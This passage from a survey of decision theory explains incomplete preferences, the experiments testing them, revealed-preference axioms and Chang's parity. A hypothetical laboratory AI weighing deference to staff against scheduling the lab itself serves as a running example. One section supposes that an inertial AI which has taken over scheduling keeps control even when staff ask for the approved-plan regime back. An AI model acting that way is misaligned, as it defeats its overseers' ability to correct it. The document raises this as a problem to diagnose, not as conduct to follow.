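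Another rule, which Lehrer and Teper studied, makes the ranking complete by using a weaker condition. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe it as the opposite of Bewley's: one act is at least as good as another if at least one probability favours it or makes them equal. The resulting ranking is not transitive. Our act and 0 are equally good, and so are 0 and the act with 0.4 added, but the improved act is plainly better than the original. Savage's relation "is not preferred to" failed to be transitive in the same way.

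The cautious rule lets an observer detect the gaps it fills in an agent's preferences. The opposite bet to our act loses 10 if the event happens and pays 5 if it does not. A fair coin toss between the act and the opposite bet has an expected value of 0 whether or not the event happens. A toss between 0 and the opposite bet has an expected value as low as −2, when the event's probability is 0.6. The cautious agent therefore prefers the first toss, although it chose 0 over the act when offered only those two. Independence rules out this reversal for an agent that really ranked 0 above the act. Gilboa and colleagues cite a general result that if an agent's choices follow the cautious rule, its preferences over such mixtures reveal its whole incomplete ranking.

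### An experiment with two urns

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) tested whether people's preferences have gaps of the kind Bewley describes. Each participant made 21 choices between two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing a ball of a colour picked in advance. The first urn's mix was known and varied across the choices, so that its chance of winning went from 100 per cent to 0 in steps of five percentage points. The second urn's mix was unknown and stayed the same. Participants could also choose a third option, labelled as indifference, which let a fair random device pick the urn.

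The design works as a repeated sweetening test, because each five-point step makes the known urn slightly better or worse. Someone who uses a single probability for the unknown urn, or who judges that urn by its worst case, should choose the random device at most once.

Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of their 55 participants from the main analysis because they made choices at the extremes that could not be in their interest, such as turning down a certain win. Among the other 35, 23 per cent never chose the random device, 29 per cent chose it once and 48 per cent at least twice. Most of those who chose it repeatedly did so at consecutive steps, as expected if their preferences had a gap.

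Cettolin and Riedl then checked whether people were simply careless about small differences. In a second experiment with 50 new participants, they replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50, and 90 per cent of those in the analysis chose the random device at most once. A third experiment, with 53 participants, raised the unknown urn's prize to €20. If people have a range of probabilities for that urn, the better prize should move their gap to higher chances of winning from the known urn. Participants did use the random device significantly more often when those chances were 55 and 60 per cent. They also used it more often overall, 2.6 times on average instead of 2.1, but that difference was not statistically significant.

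The published version of the study is more cautious. Some people with complete preferences may like to randomise, because a mixture protects them against being wrong about the unknown urn. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added a test to distinguish this taste for randomising from incomplete preferences. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) explains that the test measured how much participants would pay to randomise and treated a price of zero as a sign of incomplete preferences. Among the people with the unusual pattern, about half fitted incomplete preferences, about a third fitted a taste for randomising, and the rest fitted both. Since roughly half of all participants had shown the pattern, perhaps a quarter of all participants are clear cases of incomplete preferences.

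Halevy and colleagues ran their own experiment, in which 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger and could randomise between the bets. They randomised in 63 per cent of rounds. Indifference could explain 32 per cent of these rounds, and a broad class of complete preferences that favour mixing could explain another 38 per cent. Neither could explain the remaining 30 per cent, which Halevy and colleagues treat as a lower bound on incompleteness. Bewley's model assumes transitivity, so it may still not fit some people, since *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports choices that depart from transitivity as well as completeness.

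None of this tests Bewley's inertia assumption. Cettolin and Riedl note that their random device was neither a default nor the status quo. Halevy and colleagues had to replace inertia with randomisation to apply Bewley's model, because their participants had no status quo to keep.

### The status quo for an AI with a new option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe the status quo as doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision. For an employee with a health plan these are the same, since the plan continues if she does nothing. They can differ for the laboratory AI, whose previous decision was to follow approved plans. To keep doing that, it has to write a plan each week and send it to the staff. If it does nothing, the laboratory may stand idle, or the new software may start the AI's own schedule automatically.

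To set tastes aside, suppose the AI has settled how much deference is worth. K has a utility of 0. N has a utility of 10 if the AI's schedule works well and −5 if it does not, and the AI's probabilities of success range from 0.3 to 0.6. An idle laboratory has a utility of −8.

| Status quo | Choice with inertia | Choice by the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| K, the AI's previous practice | K | K |
| N, which starts unless the AI stops it | N | K |
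| An idle laboratory | K or N | K |
| None | Not determined | K |

In the third row, the AI strictly prefers both K and N to an idle laboratory, so inertia allows it to switch to either one but does not determine which. The last row might apply to a system that starts each week with no record of earlier weeks and no default in its instructions. Bewley's theory does not determine which row describes a given AI. To use it, developers would need to know what the system treats as its starting point, which may depend on something as minor as how they describe the change in permissions.

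A default can also affect a choice without inertia. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, point out that the choice of a default may carry information, so an employee who knows little about pensions might do well to keep the contribution already on the form. Likewise, the AI could take an automatic start as a sign that its developers expect N to work. If this raised its lowest probability of success from 0.3 to 0.35, it would strictly prefer N. The developers could try to separate the two explanations by telling the AI that they had picked the default at random, which would remove its reason to infer anything from the default but leave inertia in place.

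The difference matters most if the AI has already taken over the scheduling. Years of sending plans to the staff are consistent with both the cautious rule and inertia. If the staff later ask for K again, a cautious AI hands the schedule back, but an inertial AI with the same beliefs keeps it, because N is now the status quo and the AI does not strictly prefer K to N.

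## Eliaz and Ok on telling indecision from indifference

An agent with a gap in its preferences still chooses something, whether it keeps the status quo, takes the safest option or tosses a coin, so the revealed-preference approach treats its preferences as complete. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that a single choice between two options cannot refute this, because an agent with complete preferences could have made the same choice.

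Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that an observer can better tell indecision from indifference by using choices from several menus, which are sets of options available at the same time. If the observer knows every option the agent would be willing to take from each menu, some patterns of choice fit an agent with a gap in its preferences but no agent with complete preferences.

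### The weak axiom and its replacement

A complete and transitive ranking produces choices that obey the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP). Eliaz and Ok replaced WARP with a weaker condition, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-Inferiority (WARNI). The two axioms differ in a single word if WARP is stated as it is in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022).

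- **WARP**: the agent accepts x if, for *some* option y that it accepts from this menu, there is a menu containing y from which it accepts x.
- **WARNI**: the agent accepts x if, for *every* option y that it accepts from this menu, there is a menu containing y from which it accepts x.

Under WARP, accepting x when y is available shows that x is at least as good as y, so whenever both are available and the agent accepts y, it also accepts x. Under WARNI, accepting x shows only that y is not better than x. The agent may accept y from a larger menu and still reject x, because something else on that menu is better than x.

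Eliaz and Ok proved that, for a finite set of options, choices that obey WARNI are exactly those of an agent that follows maximality with a transitive, possibly incomplete ranking. We can recover the agent's strict preferences from its choices between two options. It prefers x to y if it accepts only x when offered just x and y. From any larger menu, it accepts each option unless it prefers another on the menu. The theorem applies to any agent that chooses as if it had such a ranking, even if it never consults one.

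If preferences are complete, every accepted option beats every rejected one. Lombardi, in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, connects WARNI with a weaker requirement, that each rejected option is beaten by at least one accepted option. WARNI still rules out many patterns of choice. For example, *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* (2022) notes that it implies the axiom alpha, which says that an option the agent accepts from a menu stays acceptable when other options are removed.

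### Four menus for the laboratory AI

Let N+ be self-scheduling with slightly better results, 11 points instead of 10. With the two utility functions from Aumann's setting, the laboratory AI strictly prefers N+ to N but has a gap between K and both N and N+. A second AI also prefers N+ to N but is indifferent between N and K.

| Menu | The AI with a gap accepts | The indifferent AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
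| N, K | N and K | N and K |
| N, N+ | N+ | N+ |
| K, N+ | K and N+ | N+ |
| N, K, N+ | K and N+ | N+ |

Neither the menu of N and K nor the menu of N and N+ distinguishes the two AIs. The AIs differ once K and N+ are both available, as in the sweetening test.

When all three options are available, the AI with a gap accepts K and rejects N, although it accepts N when only N and K are available. An indifferent agent would accept both or reject both from any menu containing both, so this is evidence that the AI isn't indifferent between them. Its choices violate WARP. Since it accepts K from the full menu and accepts N from a menu that contains K, WARP requires it to accept N from the full menu too. Its choices don't violate WARNI, because it also accepts N+ from the full menu and never accepts N when N+ is available.

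The gap between K and N+ is harder to see because the AI accepts both from every menu that contains both, just as it would if they were equally good. But adding N+ to a menu makes the AI reject N, while adding K does not, and two equally good options would have the same effect on N. A slightly sweetened K would make the gap more obvious. If it were added to a menu of K and N+, the AI would reject K but still accept N+.

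In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact rationality conditions under which such patterns reveal incompleteness. They also argue that the patterns are a problem for rational choice only if the underlying ranking is complete. The AI with a gap follows maximality on all four menus and never has to take an option it considers worse than another.

### Regularity

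If an agent accepts or rejects two options together on every menu, it may be indifferent between them, or they may be unranked with no third option available to reveal this. Replacing indifference with the lack of a ranking leaves all strict preferences unchanged, so maximality permits the same choices. For this reason, Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, considers Eliaz and Ok's distinction intuitive but "not robust".

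Eliaz and Ok address the problem by requiring rankings to be regular. A ranking is regular if, whenever x and y are unranked, there is some z that the agent strictly ranks against one of them and does not rank against the other. N+ is such a z for N and K, since the AI prefers N+ to N and does not rank N+ against K. If no such z exists, a regular ranking has to count x and y as equally good. Only one regular ranking fits a full set of choices that obeys WARNI.

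In *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016), Ribeiro and Riella show that requiring regularity places no further restriction on what an agent may choose. If we start with any ranking with gaps and declare two unranked options equally good whenever no third option separates them, the new ranking is regular. No strict preference changes, so no choice changes. Choices from menus can therefore never show that an agent's ranking fails to be regular.

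Regularity is a rule for describing behavior, and it can misdescribe an agent if there are too few options. If N and K were the only options, the AI would accept both, and the rule would class it as indifferent, even though adding a sweetened N would have revealed the gap in its preferences. Gerasimou counted how many incomplete rankings with at least one indifference are regular. There are three such rankings with three options, and none is regular. With four options, 54 of 85 are regular, and with seven, 83 per cent are.

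### What the observer has to know

The theorem assumes choices from every possible menu, and six options already give 57 menus with two or more members. Developers who study a system's ordinary work don't get to pick the menus. Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, examine this situation and find that testing for complete preferences is much easier than testing for incomplete ones, which is computationally hard and may require an infinite amount of data.

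The observer also needs the whole set of acceptable options from each menu, whereas ordinary records contain one pick. Suppose the AI has a gap between K and both versions of N, and we see one pick from each of the three two-option menus. The AI always takes N+ over N, but it may take either option when K is paired with N or N+, so there are four possible records. Three of them fit a complete ranking. The fourth does not, because in it the AI takes N over K, K over N+, and N+ over N. If the AI flips a fair coin whenever K is on the menu, the developers have a one in four chance of seeing that record.

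Repeating each menu helps tell indecision from indifference. Ok and Tserenjigmid treat an option as acceptable if the agent takes it with positive frequency. In one of their examples, a person takes x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always takes y over z. No complete ranking with random tie-breaking could produce these frequencies. We would expect them if x is K, y is N+ and z is N.

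They admit that this criterion is crude. If someone chooses x over y 99 times in a hundred, both count as acceptable under it, though it is more natural to think that she prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake. A fixed tie-breaking rule can also be misclassified as a strict preference.

Finally, the agent's preferences have to stay the same from one menu to the next. An AI that preferred N in March and, after further training, K in April could produce the same reversals as one with a gap in its preferences. The preferences must also be transitive, which Eliaz and Ok assume. A theory that drops both completeness and transitivity is possible in principle, but according to *Ever since Ellsberg*, nobody has yet put one into the standard form for choice under risk and uncertainty or tested it against data.

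### Letting the agent put off the choice

Much of the difficulty comes from forcing the agent to choose. Gerasimou's (2015) *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* models an agent that takes an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise takes nothing. Gerasimou illustrates this with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if the shop had not stocked the other.

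For an agent of this kind, two options are enough to distinguish a gap from indifference. An indifferent AI accepts both N and K, while an AI with a gap accepts neither. In general, two options are unranked if the agent never accepts either of them when both are available. This test does not depend on regularity, because replacing an indifference with a gap now changes what the agent does. Whenever the agent accepts an option, its choices obey WARP.

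The test is limited because agents also put off choices for other reasons. They may find every option too poor to accept, or have too many options to think about, and Gerasimou models each case separately. An observer can check for unattractive options by offering each one alone, as in Schelling's case, and can limit overload by keeping menus short.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer treat willingness to pay for a delay as the sign of a gap in preferences, which is stronger evidence than a delay alone. They invited people to two experimental sessions and offered them a sure gain or a lottery between two equally likely gains. Participants could commit in the first session or wait for the second. To rule out people who just didn't mind waiting, Danan and Ziegelmeyer checked whether participants still wanted to postpone when offered a small bonus for committing at once. Their measure of indecision was significantly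 above zero and about the same for lotteries of different riskiness.

Both methods need care in the laboratory case. If the AI puts off the choice by asking the staff to make it, it is already deferring to them. Deference is what makes K attractive, so an AI that firmly preferred K might do the same. A delay that favors neither option would be better evidence. For example, the AI could leave the laboratory idle for a day and then make the choice itself.

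### An experiment with gift cards

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined both approaches in one experiment. He recruited 282 people at the University of St Andrews, half for a forced-choice version and half for a free-choice version. The options were six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. Everyone made 50 decisions, each from a different menu of two, three or four pairs, and could mark as many pairs as they liked. People in the forced-choice version had to mark at least one, while those in the free-choice version could instead answer "I'm not choosing now".

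One randomly drawn menu determined each person's reward. If she had marked only some of its pairs, she now took a pair from the menu, along with £2.40 if she had marked that pair or £1.20 if she had not. If she had put off the decision, she made it now and received £2.10, so waiting cost her 30 pence. If she had marked every pair, she received £2.40 and a random pair from the menu.

Gerasimou excluded nine people who always marked everything or always put off the choice. He compared the other 273 with three models: complete preferences, incomplete preferences with maximality, and incomplete preferences with deferral. A model counted as a good fit if its total distance from a person's 50 decisions was at most five. A partly correct prediction added less to that distance than a full miss. Such a fit is unlikely to arise by chance, since none of the 10,000 random choosers he simulated for each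 version came within 13 of any model.

At least one model fitted about 55 per cent of people well. Complete preferences fitted 33 per cent best, and one of the two models of incomplete preferences fitted 22 per cent best. The two versions of the experiment produced rather different results.

| Best-fitting model | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 61 | 30 |
| Incomplete preferences with maximality | 16 | 7 |
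| Incomplete preferences with deferral | 0 | 37 |
| None of them | 61 | 61 |
| Total | 138 | 135 |

With forced choice, 12 per cent of people seemed to have incomplete preferences, compared with 33 per cent with free choice. Forcing people to choose probably hides many of the gaps in their preferences. The comparison is imperfect because the free-choice sessions took place in September 2019 and the forced-choice sessions in January 2020 and September 2021. Having too many options can't easily explain the deferrals, since people deferred 12 per cent of decisions between two pairs but only 4 per cent of decisions among four.

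Maximality, the rule in Eliaz and Ok's theorem, best explained the choices of 23 people. Gerasimou could separate indifference from gaps in preference for 16 of them, because their rankings were regular. But none of the 23 fitted the model perfectly. He settled every tie between models in favor of complete preferences.

Gerasimou also analysed the first and last 25 decisions separately. In the forced-choice version, the same model fitted best in both halves and overall for 50 of the 77 people who fitted any model. In the free-choice version, this was true of only 15 out of 74. Seventeen people in that version went from incomplete preferences to complete ones, and eight went the other way. Gerasimou suggests that some people learned their preferences during the session. Some of the switching may also be noise, because 25 decisions are too few to separate three models well. Either way, the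 overall shares are more reliable than the classification of any one person.

### An option with no menu data

All four menus in the laboratory example contain N or N+, so each offers the AI control of the schedule. No menu in its record from the years of approved plans does. We could infer nothing about where N ranks even from a complete record of the AI's choices among the older options. We can extend any ranking that fits that record by putting N above everything else, below everything else, or in a gap with everything else, and the larger ranking is still transitive and agrees with every choice the AI has made.

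The developers can narrow the possibilities only by adding assumptions. They might assume that the AI cares only about results and deference, and weighs them the same way in every task. Its choices about minor matters, such as who schedules a single afternoon, would then be evidence about N. But the higher stakes of running the whole laboratory may change the AI's attitude, as in Hill's example of the two bets, and the developers could not tell from its choices about afternoons whether they do.

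As a compromise, the developers could adapt Gerasimou's payment scheme. They could ask the AI to mark every acceptable option on each of 50 menus, then draw one menu at random and carry out an option the AI marked on it. Each menu would have a 2 per cent chance of being drawn, which gives the AI some reason to answer as it would act. If the developers won't take that chance with N, they have to exclude it from the draw, and if the AI knows they have done so, the question about N is hypothetical.

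## Chang's parity as a fourth relation between options

Aumann, Bewley, and Eliaz and Ok describe what an agent prefers and take no position on how good its options are. The philosopher Ruth Chang asks how the options themselves compare. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative in some respects, and it seems wrong to rank either above the other or to call them equal. Many philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable and stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par.

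Chang argues against what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that if two items are comparable in value, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. If "incomparable" simply meant that none of these relations holds, the thesis would be true by definition. Against this definition, Chang imagines someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls all other pairs incomparable. This person has overlooked equality, not just misused a word. So comparability must mean more than a particular list of relations. On her account, two items are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, one that describes how they are related ("a whole lot worse than") and not merely how they are not ("not better than").

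Every comparison must also be made in some respect, such as creativity. The laboratory AI's options, following approved plans (K) and doing its own scheduling (N), might be compared by how good they are as ways of running the laboratory. Chang allows this respect to be just a list of what matters, here results and deference.

### The small-improvement argument

The first stage of Chang's case is the argument behind the sweetening test, applied to value instead of preference. It has three premises:

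1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

The last two premises rule out equality, as in Raz's case of law and music, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse or equal) holds between A and B. For example, Chang compares a career in corporate law with one in philosophy, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

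A skeptic about parity could say that one career is better and we just don't know which. Chang answers with the case of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better. A more fragrant jasmine would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to believe that she is missing some fact about her own taste. Chang also imagines an appointments committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She says the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence for a ranking. This example seems less convincing than the tea, since a careful committee can more easily be wrong about talent than a drinker can about what she likes.

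A more abstract version of the argument doesn't depend on a judgment about any particular pair. Suppose that one extra dollar of salary can never turn a legal career from worse than a philosophical one into better. We start with a legal career so badly paid that it is worse, and add a dollar at a time until it is better. At some salary in between, it must be neither. If the careers were equally good at that salary, then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse. One dollar would then turn it from worse into better, which contradicts the supposition, so the careers can't be equally good either.

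In *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz survey how philosophers have interpreted such cases. Some say the items are incomparable, and others say it is vague which of the three usual relations holds. Chang needs a second argument to show that at least some of the items are comparable.

### The chaining argument

Imagine a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo. Each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same, and the series ends with Talentlessi, who is a very bad sculptor. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

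1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is far more creative.
3. A series of sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and neighbors in it differ only slightly and in one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with that sculptor's neighbors.
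5. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. So some fourth relation holds between them.

Step 4 is an instance of what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. She defends it by arguing that if there is some difference in value between two very different items, a tiny change to one can hardly leave no difference at all, "not even a zero difference".

Step 3 could fail if many small changes eventually bring in a new consideration. If a lawyer's salary rises gradually from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the career puts the lawyer among the very rich, which may matter in its own right. Chang needs only one series of changes that brings in no new consideration, and the sculptor example seems to provide one.

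She also restricts step 4 to cases where the relevant considerations can be traded off against each other. Suppose that nobody can compare your well-being with mine, so one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good for both of us and better for one. The outcomes (10, 9) and (9, 10), with your well-being first, are then incomparable. But raising your well-being in the second outcome from 9 to 10 produces (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). One small change has made the outcomes comparable, yet Chang accepts that the original two were incomparable.

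We can build a similar series for the laboratory by keeping N's deference score at 2 and varying its results score. We treat the AI's two utility functions from Aumann's setting as two acceptable ways of weighing results against deference. K is then better than N if N scores 4 or less on results, and neither is better if N scores from 5 to 33. A defender of parity can say that when N's score rises from 4 to 5, N goes from being worse than K to being on a par with it, and the two remain comparable. Someone who thinks N and K are incomparable from 5 to 33 must say that the one extra point removes comparability altogether.

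### Is the argument a sorites?

A sorites argument uses many harmless-looking steps to reach a false conclusion. For example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. The argument fails because "rich" has no sharp boundary. Elson thinks the chaining argument may fail in the same way.

Chang anticipates this problem, pointing out that mathematical induction has the same form and is sound, and arguing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative". Elson accepts the second point for the sake of argument but replies that the vagueness could lie elsewhere. Mozart and Michelangelo might be definitely incomparable even if the incomparability begins at no exact point in the series, just as a millionaire is definitely rich even though no particular pound made them rich. If the boundary of "comparable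 with Mozart" were vague in this way, we would expect step 4 to seem compelling even though it was false.

If the boundary is instead sharp, the argument isn't a sorites, but step 4 denies that the boundary exists, so nobody who believes in the boundary will grant the step. *Parity and Comparability* (Andersson 2016) raises the related worry that Chang may be begging the question by assuming the principle behind step 4, and that this principle leaves very little room for anything to be incomparable.

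Chang can reply to Elson that "comparable", unlike "bald" or "round", doesn't seem to come in degrees, which suggests that it isn't vague. She admits that this may not be decisive, and it probably isn't, since "heap", the original sorites word, doesn't obviously come in degrees either. She can reply to Andersson that her restriction leaves room for incomparability wherever considerations cannot be traded off. But a critic could say that musical and sculptural creativity cannot be traded off. Chang has no general rule for deciding which considerations can be, and recommends looking at each case.

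Elson's criticism shows that the chaining argument gives a committed believer in incomparability little reason to accept parity instead. He doesn't claim to have refuted parity, and he can't prove that the argument is a sorites, because that would require knowing independently that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. Parity remains a possible account of hard cases, but it doesn't follow from the failure of the three usual relations.

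### Defining parity by what is better than what

In earlier work, Chang described parity as a difference in value that has a size but favors neither item. She compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 air miles in no particular direction. Carlson finds this analogy "seriously flawed" in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness* (2007), because one item can have more value than another but a city cannot have more distance than another. And when two kitchen appliances differ in price, one costs more, so there is an underlying difference that favors one side.

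He defines parity using only the relation "better than". Call c almost better than b if c is not better than b, but either everything better than c is better than b, or c is better than everything that b is better than. Two items a and b are then on a par if neither is better than the other and there is some third item c such that

- c is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or
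- one of them is better than c and the other is almost better than c.

One of the usual relations (better, worse or equally good) still holds between the third item and one member of the pair, but a small change to the item would end it. A chaining step is supposed to keep the two comparable after that change, and further steps extend comparability to the other member. On this definition, parity is symmetric, and nothing is on a par with itself. Parity is not transitive, since a can be on a par with b, and b with c, while a is better than c.

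Carlson accepts that his definition of parity depends on a slightly strengthened chaining argument. Chang's well-being example shows how much this matters. Each outcome in the example lists two people's well-being as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The outcome (10, 9) is better than (10, 0), while (9, 10) is almost better than (10, 0), because it is better than everything that (10, 0) is better than. Carlson's definition therefore puts (9, 10) and (10, 0) on a par, whereas Chang calls them incomparable. The chaining argument doesn't apply here because one person's well-being can't be traded off against the other's. A list of which outcomes are better than which doesn't include that information, so the list can be the same whether two outcomes are on a par or incomparable.

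### Ranges of value

Joshua Gert proposed that each item has a range of values instead of a single one, and that one item is better than another only if its whole range lies higher. Chang's *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005) shows that this rule can't allow for small improvements. Suppose that N's range is 3 to 6 and K's is 4 to 7. The ranges overlap, so neither option is better. Any improved K must have a range entirely above 7, which also makes it better than N.

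Chang proves that, under some plausible assumptions, only one rule for comparing ranges allows parity. Under this rule, one item is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high as the other's and the ranges are not identical. Two items are on a par only if one range lies strictly inside the other.

Fruit juice also provides a counterexample to this rule. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are all on a par in taste. A mixture of any two could be better than both of its ingredients without being better than the third juice, which tastes quite different. But under the rule, three items that are all on a par must have nested ranges, and anything better than the items with the widest and narrowest ranges is also better than the item with the middle one. So the rule doesn't allow one of the three mixtures. Chang concludes that no reasonable model of this kind can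 represent parity.

### Opposite preferences, both permissible

In *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2008) kept another of Gert's ideas, that claims about value are claims about which preferences are permissible. He added preferential gaps to the possible attitudes, which let him distinguish parity from incomparability.

| How x and y compare | Which attitudes are permissible |
|---|---|
| x is better | Only a preference for x |
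| Equally good | Only indifference |
| On a par | A preference for x and a preference for y, perhaps among others |
| Incomparable | Only a preferential gap |

In a later paper, also called *Value Relations*, Rabinowicz (2011) counts 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes, since there are four attitudes and at least one must be permissible. Four of the combinations are forms of parity, and seven fit none of the familiar relations.

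His formal model is a set of permissible rankings, in which x is better than y if every ranking puts x higher. It can handle the fruit juices with three rankings, one for each fruit. Each ranking puts the two mixtures containing its fruit first, that fruit's own juice second, the remaining mixture third, and the other two juices last. Every mixture then ranks above its own ingredients in all three rankings, but below the juice it doesn't contain in one of them.

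Rabinowicz's model resembles the multi-utility representation of Dubra and colleagues, in which a set of utility functions together describes one agent. In Rabinowicz's model, however, each ranking is one that an agent could permissibly have, so an agent with any one of them may have no gaps in their preferences.

*The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations* (Rossi 2017) examines an objection to this account. If preferring x to y involves judging that x is better, it is hard to see how someone could prefer x while believing that x and y are on a par. Rabinowicz replies that a preference can consist of separate attitudes to x and y, one stronger than the other, instead of a comparison. A traveller can favor a trip to Australia more than a trip to South Africa without believing that the Australian trip is better.

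### Parity without a gap, and a gap without parity

Parity is a relation between the values of two options, whereas a preferential gap is a feature of an agent's attitudes toward them. Either can occur without the other.

Suppose N and K are on a par because it is equally reasonable to give results four times the weight of deference or to do the reverse. An AI that always gives results four times the weight of deference strictly prefers N, so it has no preferential gap between the two options. It has also made no mistake, on Rabinowicz's analysis.

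Suppose K is the better way to run the laboratory, perhaps because unapproved experiments are dangerous enough to outweigh the extra results. An AI whose preferences depend on both weightings still has a gap between N and K. The options are not on a par, so the AI's attitude doesn't match their values. The AI might also judge that they are on a par, but that judgment would be a false belief about value.

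Finding a gap in the AI's preferences would therefore not show developers that N is as acceptable as K, and accepting that N and K are on a par would not help them predict which one the AI will choose.

Johan Gustafsson thinks that values and preferences correspond more closely. *Sur la symétrie présumée entre valeurs et préférences* (Rossi 2014) reconstructs his view as holding that every relation between values has a matching relation of preference. So if items can be on a par in value, an agent can also hold them "preferentially on a par", an attitude distinct from preference, indifference and a preferential gap. Two items are on a par in value exactly when an agent is required to have this attitude towards them. Gustafsson's main reason is that one can restate the small-improvement and chaining arguments, along with the objections to them, in terms of required preferences.

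Rossi replies that this depends on what preferences are. If they were judgments of value, the match would be trivial, because holding two options on a par would just mean judging that they are. But the definition would then be circular, because two options would be on a par exactly when one ought to judge that they are. Even if Gustafsson is right, an agent can lack the attitude that the values require, so the laboratory examples remain valid.

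### What parity would add to a description of an AI

An AI has a preferential gap between N and K if it has compared them carefully and found the matter unsettled, but also if it has no attitude to N at all. Chang complains that the incomplete rankings of decision theory "underdescribe" the attitudes a rational agent can have, and the complaint seems fair here. Describing the first AI's attitude as "comparable but not settled" would show that both results and deference matter to the AI in this choice.

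If the AI follows maximality, its choices from menus cannot reveal this attitude, because in both cases it has no strict preference between N and K.

Developers could learn more by changing N a great deal, at least in hypothetical questions. An AI that compares the two options should favor K if self-scheduling would produce no results, and favor N if it would produce far more. An AI with no attitude to any version of N would have no reason to respond to either change. But this test shows only that the AI compares K with very bad and very good versions of N. To infer that it also compares K with the original N, we would have to apply the chaining argument to attitudes. Elson's objection would then apply again, because the AI might stop comparing somewhere between those extremes.

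They could also ask the AI to explain its hesitation and check whether its reasons change when the scores do. If it mentions a loss of deference only when the plan involves one, this is modest evidence that it is weighing the options. A language model's explanation is weaker evidence, because the model has learned from much human writing about hard choices and could give a suitable answer without weighing the options.

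A series of choices might also indicate whether an AI treats two options as on a par or has a bare gap between them. Chang distinguishes three reasons why either option might be permissible. If the options are equally good, earlier choices don't matter. If they are incomparable, reason gives no answer about which to take. If they are on a par, either is permissible, but only given certain assumptions about the agent's other choices. For example, someone who passes up an improved N for K should not then swap K for the original N. An AI that kept to this restriction would be behaving as Chang thinks an agent should when options are on a par. But an AI with a bare gap could also keep to it, to avoid ending up with something it likes less than what it could have had.

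## Options never considered and whether preferences over them exist

When its permissions changed, the laboratory AI gained an option it had never been able to take but may already have thought of. In its years of following approved plans (K), it may have read about laboratories that run themselves, or noticed that its own drafts would have finished more experiments than the versions the staff sent back. If so, it had represented doing its own scheduling (N) before that option was available. Other options may never have come up in its reasoning. For example, it might be able to trade idle machine time with another laboratory, but perhaps nobody, including the AI, has thought of this.

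In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can be unaware of something because she lacks the concept or because it has slipped her mind. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, the climate was not among the reasons for preferring it to imported coal, and the decision-makers presumably never considered large-scale wind or solar power.

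On this definition, whether an AI is aware of an option depends on the decision it is making. The laboratory AI might explain trading machine time well if asked, but still be unaware of the option while writing Monday's plan.

### Four states that could lie behind the same record

The AI's record contains no choice between N and K. At least four different states are compatible with that.

| State | What is true of the AI | What could change the situation |
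|---|---|---|
| Settled ranking that nobody has observed | It prefers N, prefers K or is indifferent | Observing or questioning it |
| Vague ranking | Each way of making its preferences precise ranks the pair, but they disagree | Deciding how to make them precise |
| Preferential gap | It weakly prefers neither option to the other | A change in its preferences |
| Unawareness | It gives N neither a value nor a probability | Coming to represent N |

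Careful questioning can uncover a settled ranking only if the AI already has one. If the AI is unaware of an option, asking about it makes the AI aware of it, so the answer describes the AI's preferences after the question.

### Preference as a disposition to rank

Whether the AI had a ranking before anyone asked depends partly on what a preference is. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson considers the worry that completeness would require an agent to form an opinion about every possible pair of options, which no limited mind could do. He suggests that a preference relation between two options is a disposition to rank them in a certain way if the agent compared them. The ranking must be psychologically real once she compares them, but it need not exist beforehand.

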